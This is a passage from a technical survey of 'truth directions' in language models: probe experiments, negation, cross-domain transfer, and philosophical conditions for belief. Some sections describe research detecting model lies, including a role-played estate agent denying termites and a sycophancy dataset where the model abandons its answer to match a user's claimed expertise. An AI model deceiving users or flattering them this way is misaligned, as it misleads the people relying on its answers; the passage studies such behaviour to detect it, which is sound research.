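True sentences may get high readings because they resemble sentences in the model's training data. Marks and Tegmark's control for likely text counts against the simplest version of this idea, that the direction just encodes how probable the sentence is. Haller and colleagues tested a subtler version by altering statements to look less like ordinary text.

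They added typos and stray punctuation, changed the word order to imitate Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have"), and translated statements into French and Spanish. They then measured how unusual each altered dataset was for a model by its average perplexity. For a text with tokens $u_1, \dots, u_N$, this is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log P(u_i \mid u_1, \dots, u_{i-1})\Big)$$

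A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. For the OLMo models, whose training data are public, perplexity closely tracked how rare the statements' word sequences were in those data.

The researchers trained and tested a new probe on each altered dataset, so a poor score means that true and false statements have become harder to separate in the activations. In the usual transfer test, which reuses an old probe, a poor score may mean only that the probe doesn't suit the new statements.

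With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, every method had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's statements in their original form. Scores fell as perplexity rose, with slopes of −0.43 for linear probes, −0.46 for non-linear probes, and −0.64 for the model's own answers when asked whether the statement was true. Across ten models, the slope for the non-linear probe ranged from −0.07 for Gemma-3 4B to −1.53 for Llama-3.1 70B, so using a larger model did not prevent the decline. The slopes are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size, because the paper reports both −1.76 and −0.53 for the same model and kind of probe on MMLU, a collection of exam questions.

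We would expect this if the probe's reading depended on a match with memorised text. "Toronto is in Canada" has such a match, unlike "Chicago is in Canada", and if typos spoil it, the difference between the two readings shrinks.

The difference would also shrink if the model could no longer understand the sentences. If a person couldn't judge sentences because she couldn't read them, we wouldn't conclude that her judgements about legible ones are mere pattern-matching. The model's answers deteriorated at least as fast as the probes, which fits this explanation. Haller and colleagues found a similar decline on exam questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form, but those answers don't show that it could still understand the altered versions.

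Translation complicates both explanations. It reduced the probes' scores sharply without measurably raising perplexity, so unusual text can't be the whole cause of the drop. Errors by the translation software may account for some of it.

A researcher can also change the training text, for example by fine-tuning a model on many invented documents that assert a false fact, and then check whether the truth reading for that fact rises. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports high truth readings for such facts on multiple-choice questions and more moderate ones in chat transcripts. The original model, which had never seen the documents, also had high readings in the chats, so the probes may work less well in that format. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used a different internal measure, which indicates whether a model is flagging a fact as false. This measure was about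 as low for implanted falsehoods as for ordinary true facts.

If truth readings follow the training text in this way, that is evidence against the direction encoding truth itself, but not against it encoding belief. Someone who has read only textbooks containing the same error will believe the error, and an instrument that detected her beliefs should give it a high reading.

### Why text prediction might produce such a feature

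Ravfogel and colleagues hypothesize that models learn to separate true statements from false ones because true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. They worked out in detail how this could happen. Their simplest training texts consist of a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. One might be "Chicago, United States, Toronto, Canada". Both attributes are correct with probability $\rho$, and otherwise both are random.

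A model that can tell from the first pair which kind of text it is processing will predict the last attribute better. When there are many possible attributes, the average saving is

$$H_2(\rho) = -\rho\log_2\rho - (1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

The advantage is one bit when half of the texts are true and about 0.08 bits when 99 per cent are true, as in the main experiment. Even this small advantage was enough for the model to learn the distinction.

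The mechanism compares what the model has memorised with what is in the text. When the toy model processes "Chicago, Canada", it adds the memorised attribute, "United States", and subtracts the one in the text, "Canada". It also subtracts "Chicago" and adds "Toronto", the subject that belongs with "Canada". If each has a strength of 1, these changes add −1, 1, 1 and −1 to the activation, and the squares of these numbers sum to 4. For "Chicago, United States", the additions and subtractions cancel.

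The next step, normalisation, divides an activation by its length. Suppose the rest of the activation has a squared length of 5 and doesn't overlap with these four numbers. The total length is $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2, after the true pair and $\sqrt{9} = 3$ after the false one. A component of size 1 that favours the correct second attribute becomes 0.45 in the first case and 0.33 in the second, so the model predicts more confidently after a true pair. The researchers prove that, in this toy model, a linear probe can separate the two cases only after normalisation.

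The model learns in two phases because it needs a memorised answer before it can make the comparison. In a version where the model learned all its own weights, it memorised the attributes within 1,000 batches of training examples. The linear separation appeared only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the model became less confident after false pairs. The same order appeared in small transformers with up to nine layers, trained on ordinary sentences that the researchers had paired by truth value.

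The hypothesis predicts that a false sentence should make a real model less likely to complete the next sentence correctly. In Llama-3-8B, two false sentences about which languages people speak made the correct completion about 4.5 times less likely than two true ones. Steering along the mass-mean direction tended to raise its probability again, even after false sentences. The model might partly be copying a pattern of wrong answers, but the steering result suggests the truth direction is involved.

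Evidence that false statements cluster in real text is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues used news articles in which annotators had marked each event as certain to have happened or certain not to have happened. Two events from the same article were both marked as certain not to have happened about twice as often as chance would predict. But a sentence about an event that didn't happen can be true, as in "the talks did not take place", so these labels are a poor measure of how often false assertions occur together.

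In the toy model, an attribute counts as "true" if it is the usual one for that subject in the training data. If most texts about a subject contained the same error, the mechanism would classify the error as true and the correction as false. This is probably the best theoretical reason to think that a truth direction encodes a correlate. Ravfogel and colleagues' general hypothesis allows for a model that classifies common errors correctly. A popular myth might still appear mostly alongside other errors, and a larger model could use that pattern to classify it as false. Their toy model can't show this because its errors are random, and they describe its mechanism as probably one of several.

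### What would make it a representation of truth?

Suppose a direction gives high readings to both truths and popular myths. We could say it represents truth and is sometimes wrong, or represents popularity and is always right. The readings fit both interpretations, so choosing between them requires a theory of what makes a state represent one thing rather than another.

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Fred Dretske started from covariation. A signal carries the information that something is so only if the signal guarantees it. Since beliefs can be false and information in this sense can't, representation must involve more than carrying information. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske therefore appealed to functions. During learning, an internal state comes to control behaviour because of what it indicates, and so acquires the function of indicating it. The state misrepresents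 when it fails to perform that function.

To decide what a truth direction represents, we would have to ask what made it useful in training. In the toy model, a mismatch with the usual attribute was useful because it predicted further mismatches, so the direction's function is apparently to indicate a mismatch with the usual text. Someone who thinks the direction represents truth could answer that the usual text about Toronto depends on where Toronto is, so truth is part of the explanation too. Philosophers have the same dispute about frogs, which snap at any small dark moving thing. Most such things around a pond are flies, and it is unclear whether the frog's visual system represents flies or small dark moving things.

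Jerry Fodor proposed another way to distinguish errors from correct representations. A cow on a dark night may make someone think "horse". Fodor argued that her thought is still about horses, since cows cause it only because horses do. If horses stopped causing the thought, cows would stop too, but horses would still cause it even if she learned to recognise cows in the dark.

Fodor's test favours the correlate in the toy model, because the direction's response to truth depends on its response to usual text, and not the reverse. If the researchers changed the training data so that a false attribute was the usual one, the direction would follow the usual attribute rather than the true one.

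However, this argument may also count against ordinary human beliefs. Most of us believe that Toronto is in Canada because of maps, books and other people. If all of those had put it in the United States, we would believe that instead, but our belief is still about Toronto, not maps. A state can therefore follow a cue and represent what the cue is evidence for. To tell whether it represents that or only the cue, we also have to look at how the rest of the system uses the state.

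Jacqueline Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023) holds, in Levinstein and Herrmann's summary, that a pattern of activations represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate the second condition with an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. If you reverse his tips, you get excellent forecasts based entirely on his advice, but they aren't his beliefs, since he doesn't use them when he invests. Similarly, a probe may extract accurate probabilities from a model that doesn't use them.

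*Representation in large language models* objects that this account ties representation to a particular task, which makes the concept less useful for general explanations. It also drops the account's requirement that misrepresentation be possible. But the possibility of error matters a great deal for truth directions, because it distinguishes a direction that encodes "this is true" from one that encodes "this is the sort of thing people write".

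Researchers could test whether a direction encodes truth or a correlate such as popularity by looking at how the model uses it. Suppose a popular myth has a high reading along the direction, and a researcher asks the model for a list of popular myths. A popularity feature should make the model more likely to include the myth, while a truth feature should make it less likely to. The researcher could steer along the direction during this task to see which effect it has. An ordinary true-or-false question wouldn't distinguish the two features, because both would push the model towards "true".

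### Appearances also depend on cues

A direction that responds to familiar text could still encode a seeming, because familiarity affects how true things appear to people. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) asked students to rate the truth of plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. Some statements appeared every time, and their ratings rose whether they were true or false. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

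A common explanation is that repeated statements are easier to process, and people take this ease, called fluency, as a sign of truth. Reber and Schwarz (1999) found that, even without repetition, people were more likely to judge statements true when they were printed in colours that were easier to read. Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that repetition raised the truth ratings of falsehoods even when participants knew the correct answer.

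Familiarity is one reason statements seemed true to the students in these experiments. So calling a language model's truth direction "only a correlate" could mean two things. It could mean that familiarity causes the probe's reading, which is compatible with the direction encoding a seeming, or even a belief, since the students were reporting judgements. Or it could mean that the direction records only familiarity, which would rule out both.

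Varying the cues can help show whether a direction encodes how true a statement appears or only how familiar it is. For example, a statement about an invented village may follow from facts in the prompt even though nothing like it appeared in training. Its reading should rise if the direction encodes apparent truth and stay low if the direction only records familiarity. The statement must also be an unlikely continuation, for instance because it follows an instruction to give wrong answers. Otherwise, a direction that encodes how likely the text is would give the same result as one that encodes apparent truth.

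Altered statements offer a second test. People are less inclined to judge a statement true when the text is hard to read, whether or not it is true. Haller and colleagues' results can't show whether typos lower a probe's truth readings in the same way, because they trained a new probe for each kind of alteration. Training a single probe on clean statements and applying it to misspelt ones could show this. If the readings fall for true and false statements alike, the pattern resembles the human effect, but if they all move towards the middle, the model has more likely failed to extract the statements' meaning.

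## Is there one truth direction or many?

A probe trained only on affirmative statements often fails on negated ones, but adding negations to its training data usually fixes this. One explanation is that the model has a single truth direction, which can't be identified from affirmative statements alone. Another is that it has one direction for affirmative statements and another for negated ones, and a probe trained on both kinds combines them. The number of directions matters for what they encode. A person can believe that Paris is in France, that 7 is odd and that lying to a jury is wrong, and we usually think of these as the same attitude to different contents. If a language model has a separate direction for each subject, it is less obvious that any of them encodes a belief.

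### A direction that flips with "not"

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, approached the problem by writing down what the activations should look like. They used six topics, such as the locations of cities and the symbols of chemical elements, with affirmative and negated statements on each. Let $\tau$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Their formula for an activation is

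$$h \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation for statements with the same topic and polarity. The general truth direction, $t_G$, points from false to true whatever the polarity. The polarity-sensitive truth direction, $t_P$, does so only for affirmative statements, and for negated ones it runs the opposite way. The researchers chose the two directions that brought the formula closest to the real activations.

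The product $\tau p$ is 1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 for both "Paris is in Japan" and "Paris is not in Japan". So $t_P$ tracks whether the claim would be true without the "not", rather than whether the "not" is there. In these sentences, that is the same as tracking whether the city is paired with its own country. Marks and Tegmark had suspected a second feature of this kind, a close association between terms.

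The formula also explains why probes fail on negations. A mass-mean probe trained on affirmative statements has the direction $t_G + t_P$, apart from its length. A true negated statement differs from its average by $t_G - t_P$. If $t_G$ and $t_P$ are at right angles, the probe's reading for that statement is

$$(t_G + t_P) \cdot (t_G - t_P) = |t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2$$

If $t_G$ is longer than $t_P$, the reading is positive and the probe transfers to negations. If $t_P$ is longer, the probe labels true negations false. If the lengths are equal, the probe can't tell true negations from false ones.

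In layer 12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, $t_G$ separated true from false statements, both affirmative and negated, with an AUROC of 0.98. Along $t_P$, the AUROC was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. Bürger and colleagues found similar pairs of directions in Gemma, Mistral and LLaMA-2 models.

Bürger and colleagues tested whether two directions are enough by averaging the activations of true and false statements separately within each topic, which removes most of the variation unrelated to truth. Two principal components accounted for over 60 per cent of the variance in these averages, and they lay almost exactly along $t_G$ and $t_P$. Statements joined with "and" or "or", and German translations, did not add a third prominent component. But after they removed both directions from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about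 cities, though it failed on other topics. Some information about truth is therefore specific to a topic, and they claim only that the truth subspace has *at least* two dimensions.

They also took the classifiers trained on these simple statements and tested them on replies that the model gave while playing a role, such as an estate agent selling a house with a hidden termite problem. Their own classifier, which uses $t_G$ and adjusts for polarity, separated clear lies from clearly truthful replies with 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 79 per cent for logistic regression. The transfer from sentences about chemical symbols is impressive, but the termite prompt states the fact that the agent denies, so the classifier might have detected a mismatch between the reply and the prompt.

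### A passing stage

Poulis and colleagues repeated the analysis at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In this model, probes trained on affirmative statements invert on negated ones in layers 4 to 10 and recover in the middle layers. At layer 7, $t_P$ accounted for about 38 per cent of the truth-related variance and $t_G$ for about 10 per cent. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33 per cent. By layer 16, $t_P$ was fading and $t_G$ had overtaken it.

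If the two directions are at right angles, these shares are proportional to the squared lengths in the formula above. An affirmative probe should then give a true negation a negative reading at layer 7 and a reading near zero at layer 12. The negative reading matches the inversion that Poulis and colleagues observed in the early layers. The near-zero reading matches Bürger and colleagues' finding that the affirmative direction separated negated statements badly at layer 12.

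Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional subspace reflects a transition in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth directions. They describe the early probes as mostly capturing polarity. It would be more exact to say that these probes capture whether the claim would be true without its "not", since polarity alone can't separate "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Japan". The model may first compute whether the city and country match and only later account for the negation.

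Other models may make this transition at a different depth. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, a study of small models, the independent researcher Vicidomini (2026) examined layer 14 of 28 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The affirmative direction had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. A general direction, found using both kinds of statement, scored 0.954 on the negated statements. So a general direction can be present at a layer where a probe trained on affirmative statements usually ranks false negated statements above true ones.

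In the early layers, the direction found from affirmative statements gives "Paris is not in France" a high reading, so it encodes neither a belief in the whole sentence nor its seeming true. It might encode a belief that Paris is in France, or just an association between the two names. Only the general direction in later layers could plausibly encode an attitude to the sentence itself.

### Counting, arithmetic and being asked

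Negation is a small complication. Poulis and colleagues also used statements that take several steps to check, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille". A model can check this two-city example by looking up each city, without counting, and probes separated true from false statements of this form almost perfectly. On lists of five cities, a probe trained on five-city lists reached an AUROC of 0.82, while one trained on two-city lists reached 0.57. The activations for the longer lists therefore contained information about truth that the two-city direction did not capture. Performance dropped with three cities and fell little further with four or five.

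True and false arithmetic equations became separable only in later layers. At layer 25, a probe trained on equations with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple factual statements, including negations and conjunctions. This is strong evidence that the probe detected something common to arithmetic and factual statements. But it did much worse on equations with two operations and worse still on those with three. Training on equations with two operations didn't help much, and the AUROC on those with three stayed below 0.65.

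This doesn't show that long calculations have their own truth direction. The wrong results in these equations differ from the right ones by at most 10, so the model has to calculate the value fairly precisely as it reads. A person who glances at (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 may have no belief about it, and it may seem neither true nor false to her. If the model can't do the calculation in one pass, no direction can encode its view of the result. Poulis and colleagues didn't compare the probes with the models' own true-or-false answers. The five-city lists are better evidence of separate directions, because a probe did recover much of the truth there, although those statements are also longer.

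The prompt also changed the directions. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, the directions for simple factual statements were almost at right angles to those from the bare statements. Differently worded questions gave directions close to one another. Adding a question also improved transfer from arithmetic to the simple factual statements, where probes trained on one operation averaged 1.0 and probes trained on two averaged 0.96. It did not help with the harder counting tasks.

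Two controls suggest why. When the researchers kept the question but dropped "Answer:", the directions stayed close to those from bare statements. When they kept "Answer:" but replaced the question with the nonsense phrase "Green table running bright", transfer didn't improve. The effect apparently depends on the model having a question and being about to answer it. At that point the model is probably preparing a "yes" or a "no", and the probe may partly be reading this reply. If so, one direction could work for both geography and arithmetic because questions on both topics are answered with the same words.

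### Five kinds of truth

Ying and colleagues tested a wider range of subjects in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They collected true and false statements of five kinds:

- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides";
- empirical, such as "Water boils at 100°C at sea level";
- logical, such as the claim that if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C;
- fictional, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor";
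- ethical, in which the model's reply says whether a described action is wrong.

They presented most of the statements as the model's reply to a request for a fact, and averaged the activations over the reply. Within each of the five kinds of statement, probes separated true from false with an AUROC above 0.95. A probe trained on any one kind also did well on the other four.

The same probes scored only about 0.55 on two datasets about lying. In one of them, the sycophancy dataset, the model answered a multiple-choice science question and then saw it again with a note from a user who claimed relevant expertise and preferred a particular answer. If the model switched from its original answer to the user's, the researchers counted the reply as a sycophantic lie. They compared these replies with ones in which the user preferred the model's original answer and the model kept it.

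A belief direction should give the lie a low reading, if it really is a lie. But an expert's opinion is evidence, so the model may have changed its mind. It deferred more often when it had been less confident, which we would expect whether it was lying or had changed its mind. Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only cases where the model had originally been confident, or only cases where it had originally been right. These filters make a change of mind less likely but don't rule it out. If the model did change its mind, a belief direction should give high readings to both sets of replies, and a score near chance would not be a failure.

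In the other dataset, the researchers prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. They supplied true and false statements and counted the *true* ones as lies, because these went against the user's expectations. A probe for literal truth should therefore score near 0, and a probe for the expected kind of reply should score near 1. A result near 0.55 fits neither, perhaps because the instruction and the facts shift the probe's readings in opposite directions.

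A single probe trained on all of these datasets and several earlier tests of honesty performed well on every one. Ying and colleagues take this as proof that domain-general truth directions exist. The result shows that one direction can classify all the datasets, but not that the model represents truth in the same way across them. Suppose there are three subjects, with true and false statements at (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0) for geography, (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0) for arithmetic, and (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1) for ethics. A probe trained on geography gives every statement about the other subjects a reading of 0. The direction (1, 1, 1) gives every true statement a reading of 1 and every false one a reading of −1, even though each subject has its own separate truth direction.

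The transfer among the five kinds is better evidence that they share something, since a probe trained only on definitions could not classify facts about the world if the two were as separate as in this example. The sycophancy dataset is much weaker evidence of this, because only probes trained on sycophancy classified it well.

Ying and colleagues also looked for directions at different levels of generality. They trained a probe on all subjects, removed its direction from the activations, and repeated the process to find several general directions at right angles to one another. After removing these and the directions shared by smaller groups of subjects, they found others that performed well on one subject and close to chance on the rest. They conclude that directions ranging from general to specific coexist, and call this the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis.

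Post-training seems to affect this arrangement. In the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model, probes trained on the four non-ethical kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophancy, compared with 0.62 in the post-trained version. Du's finding that truth directions barely change during post-training may therefore hold for simple facts but not for sycophancy.

### Statements read and answers produced

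*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof et al., 2025) studies probes that predict whether a model's own answer is correct, which is different from whether a statement it reads is true. The paper is therefore less direct evidence against a general truth direction than its title suggests.

Suppose a model answers that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and believes it. A belief direction should give this answer a high reading, yet the answer is labelled "incorrect". A probe can predict such mistakes only from something else, such as the model's uncertainty or the difficulty of the question. A direction for degrees of belief might help, because people tend to be less confident when they are wrong, but the probe can use any sign of an error. Those signs could easily differ between tasks. An unfamiliar name might suggest a mistake in a trivia question, while a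 long chain of steps might suggest one in a maths problem. Uncontroversial statements mostly avoid this problem, because the model presumably agrees with nearly all of the labels.

Azizian and colleagues had models answer questions from seven datasets, including trivia, biology and maths, and used another language model to mark the answers. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, probes transferred well between some trivia datasets but badly between most tasks. A probe trained on six of the datasets did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. No weighted sum of the directions found separately on the six datasets made up the difference. More elaborate probes, which could treat different kinds of input differently, did no better.

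A single probe trained on all seven datasets performed nearly as well as seven separate probes. Adding the weights of the separate probes worked about as well as joint training. The same thing happens in the example with (1, 1, 1), which shows why testing a probe on a subject left out of training is more informative than the success of a joint probe.

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) studied an intermediate case, in which the model reads a question followed by an answer the researchers supply. In five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, they computed a direction for each task by subtracting the average activation for wrong answers from the average for right ones, using 50 questions per task. The directions for science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA were mostly close to perpendicular to each other, and no pair had a cosine above 0.31.

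Even so, in two of the three smaller models, using the science direction to answer biology questions was about 20 percentage points more accurate than the usual method of picking the answer the model rates most likely. The science direction helped much less with TruthfulQA, where a direction calculated from TruthfulQA itself did far better. Namjoo and colleagues showed that the wording of TruthfulQA's answers is a clue to which are correct, so this second direction may reflect the wording and not a separate notion of truth.

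Armstrong and colleagues also used the science direction to choose among five answers that a model had generated to each trivia question. The chosen answers were 35.3 per cent accurate, slightly below the 36.0 per cent of the model's ordinary answers, though a perfect choice would have reached 46.7 per cent. The direction had succeeded with supplied answers, and they attribute its failure here to the longer and more varied form of the generated ones.

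### Directions at right angles can still agree

Both studies of correctness treat a low cosine as evidence that directions are separate. Azizian and colleagues call directions "nearly orthogonal" when their cosine is below 0.5, which is generous, since a cosine of 0.5 means an angle of 60 degrees. A more serious problem is that the cosine treats every direction in activation space as equally important, although activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. Two probes can therefore differ greatly in weights that have almost no effect on their readings.

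Ying and colleagues therefore use the Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which takes this variation into account:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the two probes' weights and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Take the weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so the directions look almost opposite. Now suppose the activations have a variance of 1 in the first number and 0.01 in the second, and the two numbers are uncorrelated. The new measure is

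$$\frac{1 - 9 \times 0.01}{1 + 9 \times 0.01} = \frac{0.91}{1.09} \approx 0.83$$

The probes actually give similar readings, because the number on which they disagree hardly varies.

Across pairs of datasets, this measure predicted how well a probe would transfer with an $R^2$ of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in transfer scores explained by a straight-line prediction. Ying and colleagues say that the geometry of the probes explains the pattern of transfer. But their formula also gives the correlation between the two probes' readings on the test statements. If a probe trained on ethics classifies ethical statements well, another probe with closely correlated readings generally will too, so the near-perfect fit is close to a restatement of the transfer results.

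An ordinary right angle between two truth directions is poor evidence that they encode separate notions of truth. The definitional and empirical directions had a cosine near zero, yet a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical statements. The transfer failures that Azizian and colleagues report are more convincing evidence of separate notions than their angles.

### Which directions affect the output?

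Ying and colleagues tested steering on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 1,024 factual questions. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured the difference between their log probabilities. Steering along the specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and steering along the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Relative to the wrong answer, the correct one typically became about 5 per cent more likely with the specific directions and about 7 per cent less likely with the general one.

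They suggest that the general direction may be a combination of specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence the output. If so, the general direction resembles (1, 1, 1) in the toy example, in that it is useful to a researcher but the model may not use it. However, the effects are small, and they depend on the general direction's training data, which included sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy did more damage than the general one, and a general direction trained only on the five kinds of truth might have behaved differently. Marks and Tegmark's direction, which came from statements about cities, had a large effect on the model's verdicts about Spanish words.

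### Why generality alone does not decide

A single direction that worked for every subject and also drove the model's behaviour would fit a belief-like state. People combine beliefs about different subjects when they reason and act, and a common format would make that easy. Many directions that each worked for only one subject would fit better with separate correlates of truth, such as familiar pairs of names in geography and a match between the stated and calculated results in arithmetic. These directions could also encode different kinds of seeming, each limited to one subject, just as seeming to remember an event differs from a law of logic seeming obvious.

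The current evidence lies between these cases. Truth directions transfer among several kinds of simple statements, but no direction has been shown both to work for every kind of statement and to guide behaviour in every setting. Even if researchers found one, it might encode a correlate of truth such as common acceptance, which applies to definitions, scientific facts and moral rules alike. Ying and colleagues generated their empirical statements by prompting a language model for basic, widely known and uncontroversial facts, so the true statements in that data are almost always the widely accepted ones.

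The fictional statements make it harder to tell what a truth direction encodes. People generally believe that Frodo carries a ring to Mordor in the story, not that a real person did so. If a direction gives "Frodo carried a ring to Mordor" the same high reading as a true sentence about the boiling point of water, it might encode belief, provided the model represents the sentence as being about the story. It might equally encode that the sentence is the accepted thing to say.

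A general truth direction could still encode seemings. Philosophers who accept perceptual, memory and intellectual seemings usually count them as one type of state with different contents. If a model has such states, a single direction could mark all of them.

Local directions don't rule out belief either. In the toy example, geography, arithmetic and ethics have separate directions, but a later layer that adds the three readings would treat truths on all three subjects alike. Whether belief requires more uniformity than that depends on what belief is. Researchers could test whether a model combines its local directions this way by steering along each one and checking whether the effects on agreement, inference and action are the same.

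## Do truth directions meet the conditions for belief?

A model that represents truths about geography, arithmetic and ethics along separate directions might still have beliefs, depending on what counts as a belief. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for calling an internal representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. Herrmann and Levinstein think it would not be very helpful to say that a model has beliefs if nothing in it meets the conditions well.

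Economists often find out what people believe by offering them bets. Someone who would rather win a dollar if it rains than if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely. A language model can't collect the dollar, and it is unclear whether it would care about it. But researchers can inspect and alter every number the model computes, which nobody can do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal mark that tags a sentence as true or false and that the model uses, along with other information, to work out what to write. They accept that many theories of belief don't require such a mark.

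### The four conditions

Accuracy means that the readings are right about most of what the model should know. If true beliefs help explain why a model performs well, then most of its beliefs on familiar matters have to be true. People who try to interpret an unknown language similarly assume that its speakers are right about everyday matters, such as whether it is raining, but don't assume this about specialized subjects such as monetary policy. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, since a model trained on text full of errors might reasonably believe those errors. They preferred accuracy because it is easier to test and better explains success. But a direction that tracks whether statements are commonly accepted would also be accurate on the statements that researchers can label.

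Coherence means that a probe's readings fit together. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same reading as "the dog is to the left of the cup", and a high reading for a sentence should go with a low one for its negation. The same probe should also work when "and" or "or" joins two sentences. Without some coherence, we couldn't say what the model's view of the world is. Researchers can test coherence without knowing which sentences are true, as in contrast-consistent search. But a direction that tracked what is true in some other possible world, where Paris is in Spain, would be just as coherent as one that tracks what is true in ours.

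Uniformity means that one way of decoding the representation works on every subject. A direction that points from false to true for cities and from true to false for numbers would not be uniform. Herrmann and Levinstein call this condition pragmatic because a uniform representation would let us read off a model's view on questions we can't answer ourselves. They grant that a model with more piecemeal representations would still have beliefs in some sense. Uniformity alone is also a very weak condition, because a direction that encoded sentence length could be perfectly uniform.

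The use condition requires a representation to play the role of a belief in producing the model's output. Suppose a prompt describes a rainy day and offers a choice of an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If a researcher changes the model's activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as less true, and the model then recommends the newspaper, that would be evidence of use. The role of a belief is hard to specify in general, because a model that aims to deceive needs true beliefs as much as an honest one does but uses them to write something different. Models also use many representations that aren't beliefs. For example, if a researcher changes the representation of the word "People" from plural to singular, the model should continue with "is" instead of "are".

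### Accuracy, coherence and uniformity

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested all four conditions on language models. They trained linear probes on the residual stream and on individual attention heads. Each layer has several heads, which work in parallel and each bring in different information from earlier tokens. Large models strongly met the accuracy condition, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour. Coherence was moderate, and training on diverse data produced directions that were consistent across domains. The results for single heads were particularly encouraging.

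The uniformity result does not show that the model treats truths about cities and truths about numbers alike. A probe trained on diverse data could have found a sum of separate directions, like (1, 1, 1) in the earlier toy example. That sum would still satisfy Herrmann and Levinstein's condition, which asks only for a single decoding method that works everywhere.

Moderate coherence is less of a problem than it sounds, because people's beliefs are only moderately coherent too. Herrmann and Levinstein say that the more coherent a representation is, the more sense it makes to call it belief-like, and they set no minimum. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) asked models several related questions to find out what they believed, and larger models gave consistent written answers more often. This is some evidence that the models hold a steady view, but a probe's readings could still be inconsistent.

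### Room for suspended judgement

Most people suspend judgement on whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. A probe with a single scale from false to true has no separate category for suspended judgement.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* uses a probe that classifies statements as true, false or neither. The probe learns from the activations at all of a statement's tokens, without labels for which tokens matter, and uses a separate set of labelled examples to determine when a score is too uncertain to count. It outperformed earlier probes across sixteen models and three datasets. The results also indicated that truth and falsehood are not opposite ends of one line in these models. Shifting activations along the probe's directions changed the models' outputs.

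A second dimension could distinguish ignorance from conflict, as a toy model shows. In this model, the first number in an activation measures support for a statement and the second measures support for its negation. A clear truth is then (1, 0), a clear falsehood (0, 1), a statement about which the model has no information (0, 0), and a disputed one (1, 1). The usual one-scale probe has the weights (1, −1), so its readings for the four are 1, −1, 0 and 0. The last two statements get the same reading even though their activations differ.

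The "neither" category in these experiments may not amount to suspended judgement. It is meant for statements about things absent from the training data, so a probe could do well by detecting unfamiliar names. But people can also suspend judgement about familiar things, such as the stars. A better test would use unknowable facts about familiar subjects, such as whether Homer's mother was left-handed.

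Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, built on this method to study how stable a belief is given the model's other commitments. They treat the probe's three categories as belief, disbelief and suspension. Suppose a model supports "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally strongly, but also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. Its belief about Oslo is then more fragile than its belief about Paris.

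To measure this, the researchers take every other statement $x$ that the model does not disbelieve and estimate the probability of the belief $P$ given $x$. The stability of $P$ is the share of these statements that leave its probability above a threshold $t$:

$$\gamma(P) = \frac{\text{number of } x \text{ with } \Pr(P \mid x) > t}{\text{number of } x}$$

Suppose there are 50 other statements that a model does not disbelieve. If the conditional probability of $P$ is above the threshold for 44 of them, the stability of $P$ is 0.88. The threshold is the lowest probability of "true" among the statements that the probe classifies as beliefs. The researchers measure the conditional probability of $P$ given a statement $x$ by running the probe on the sentence "Given $x$, $P$".

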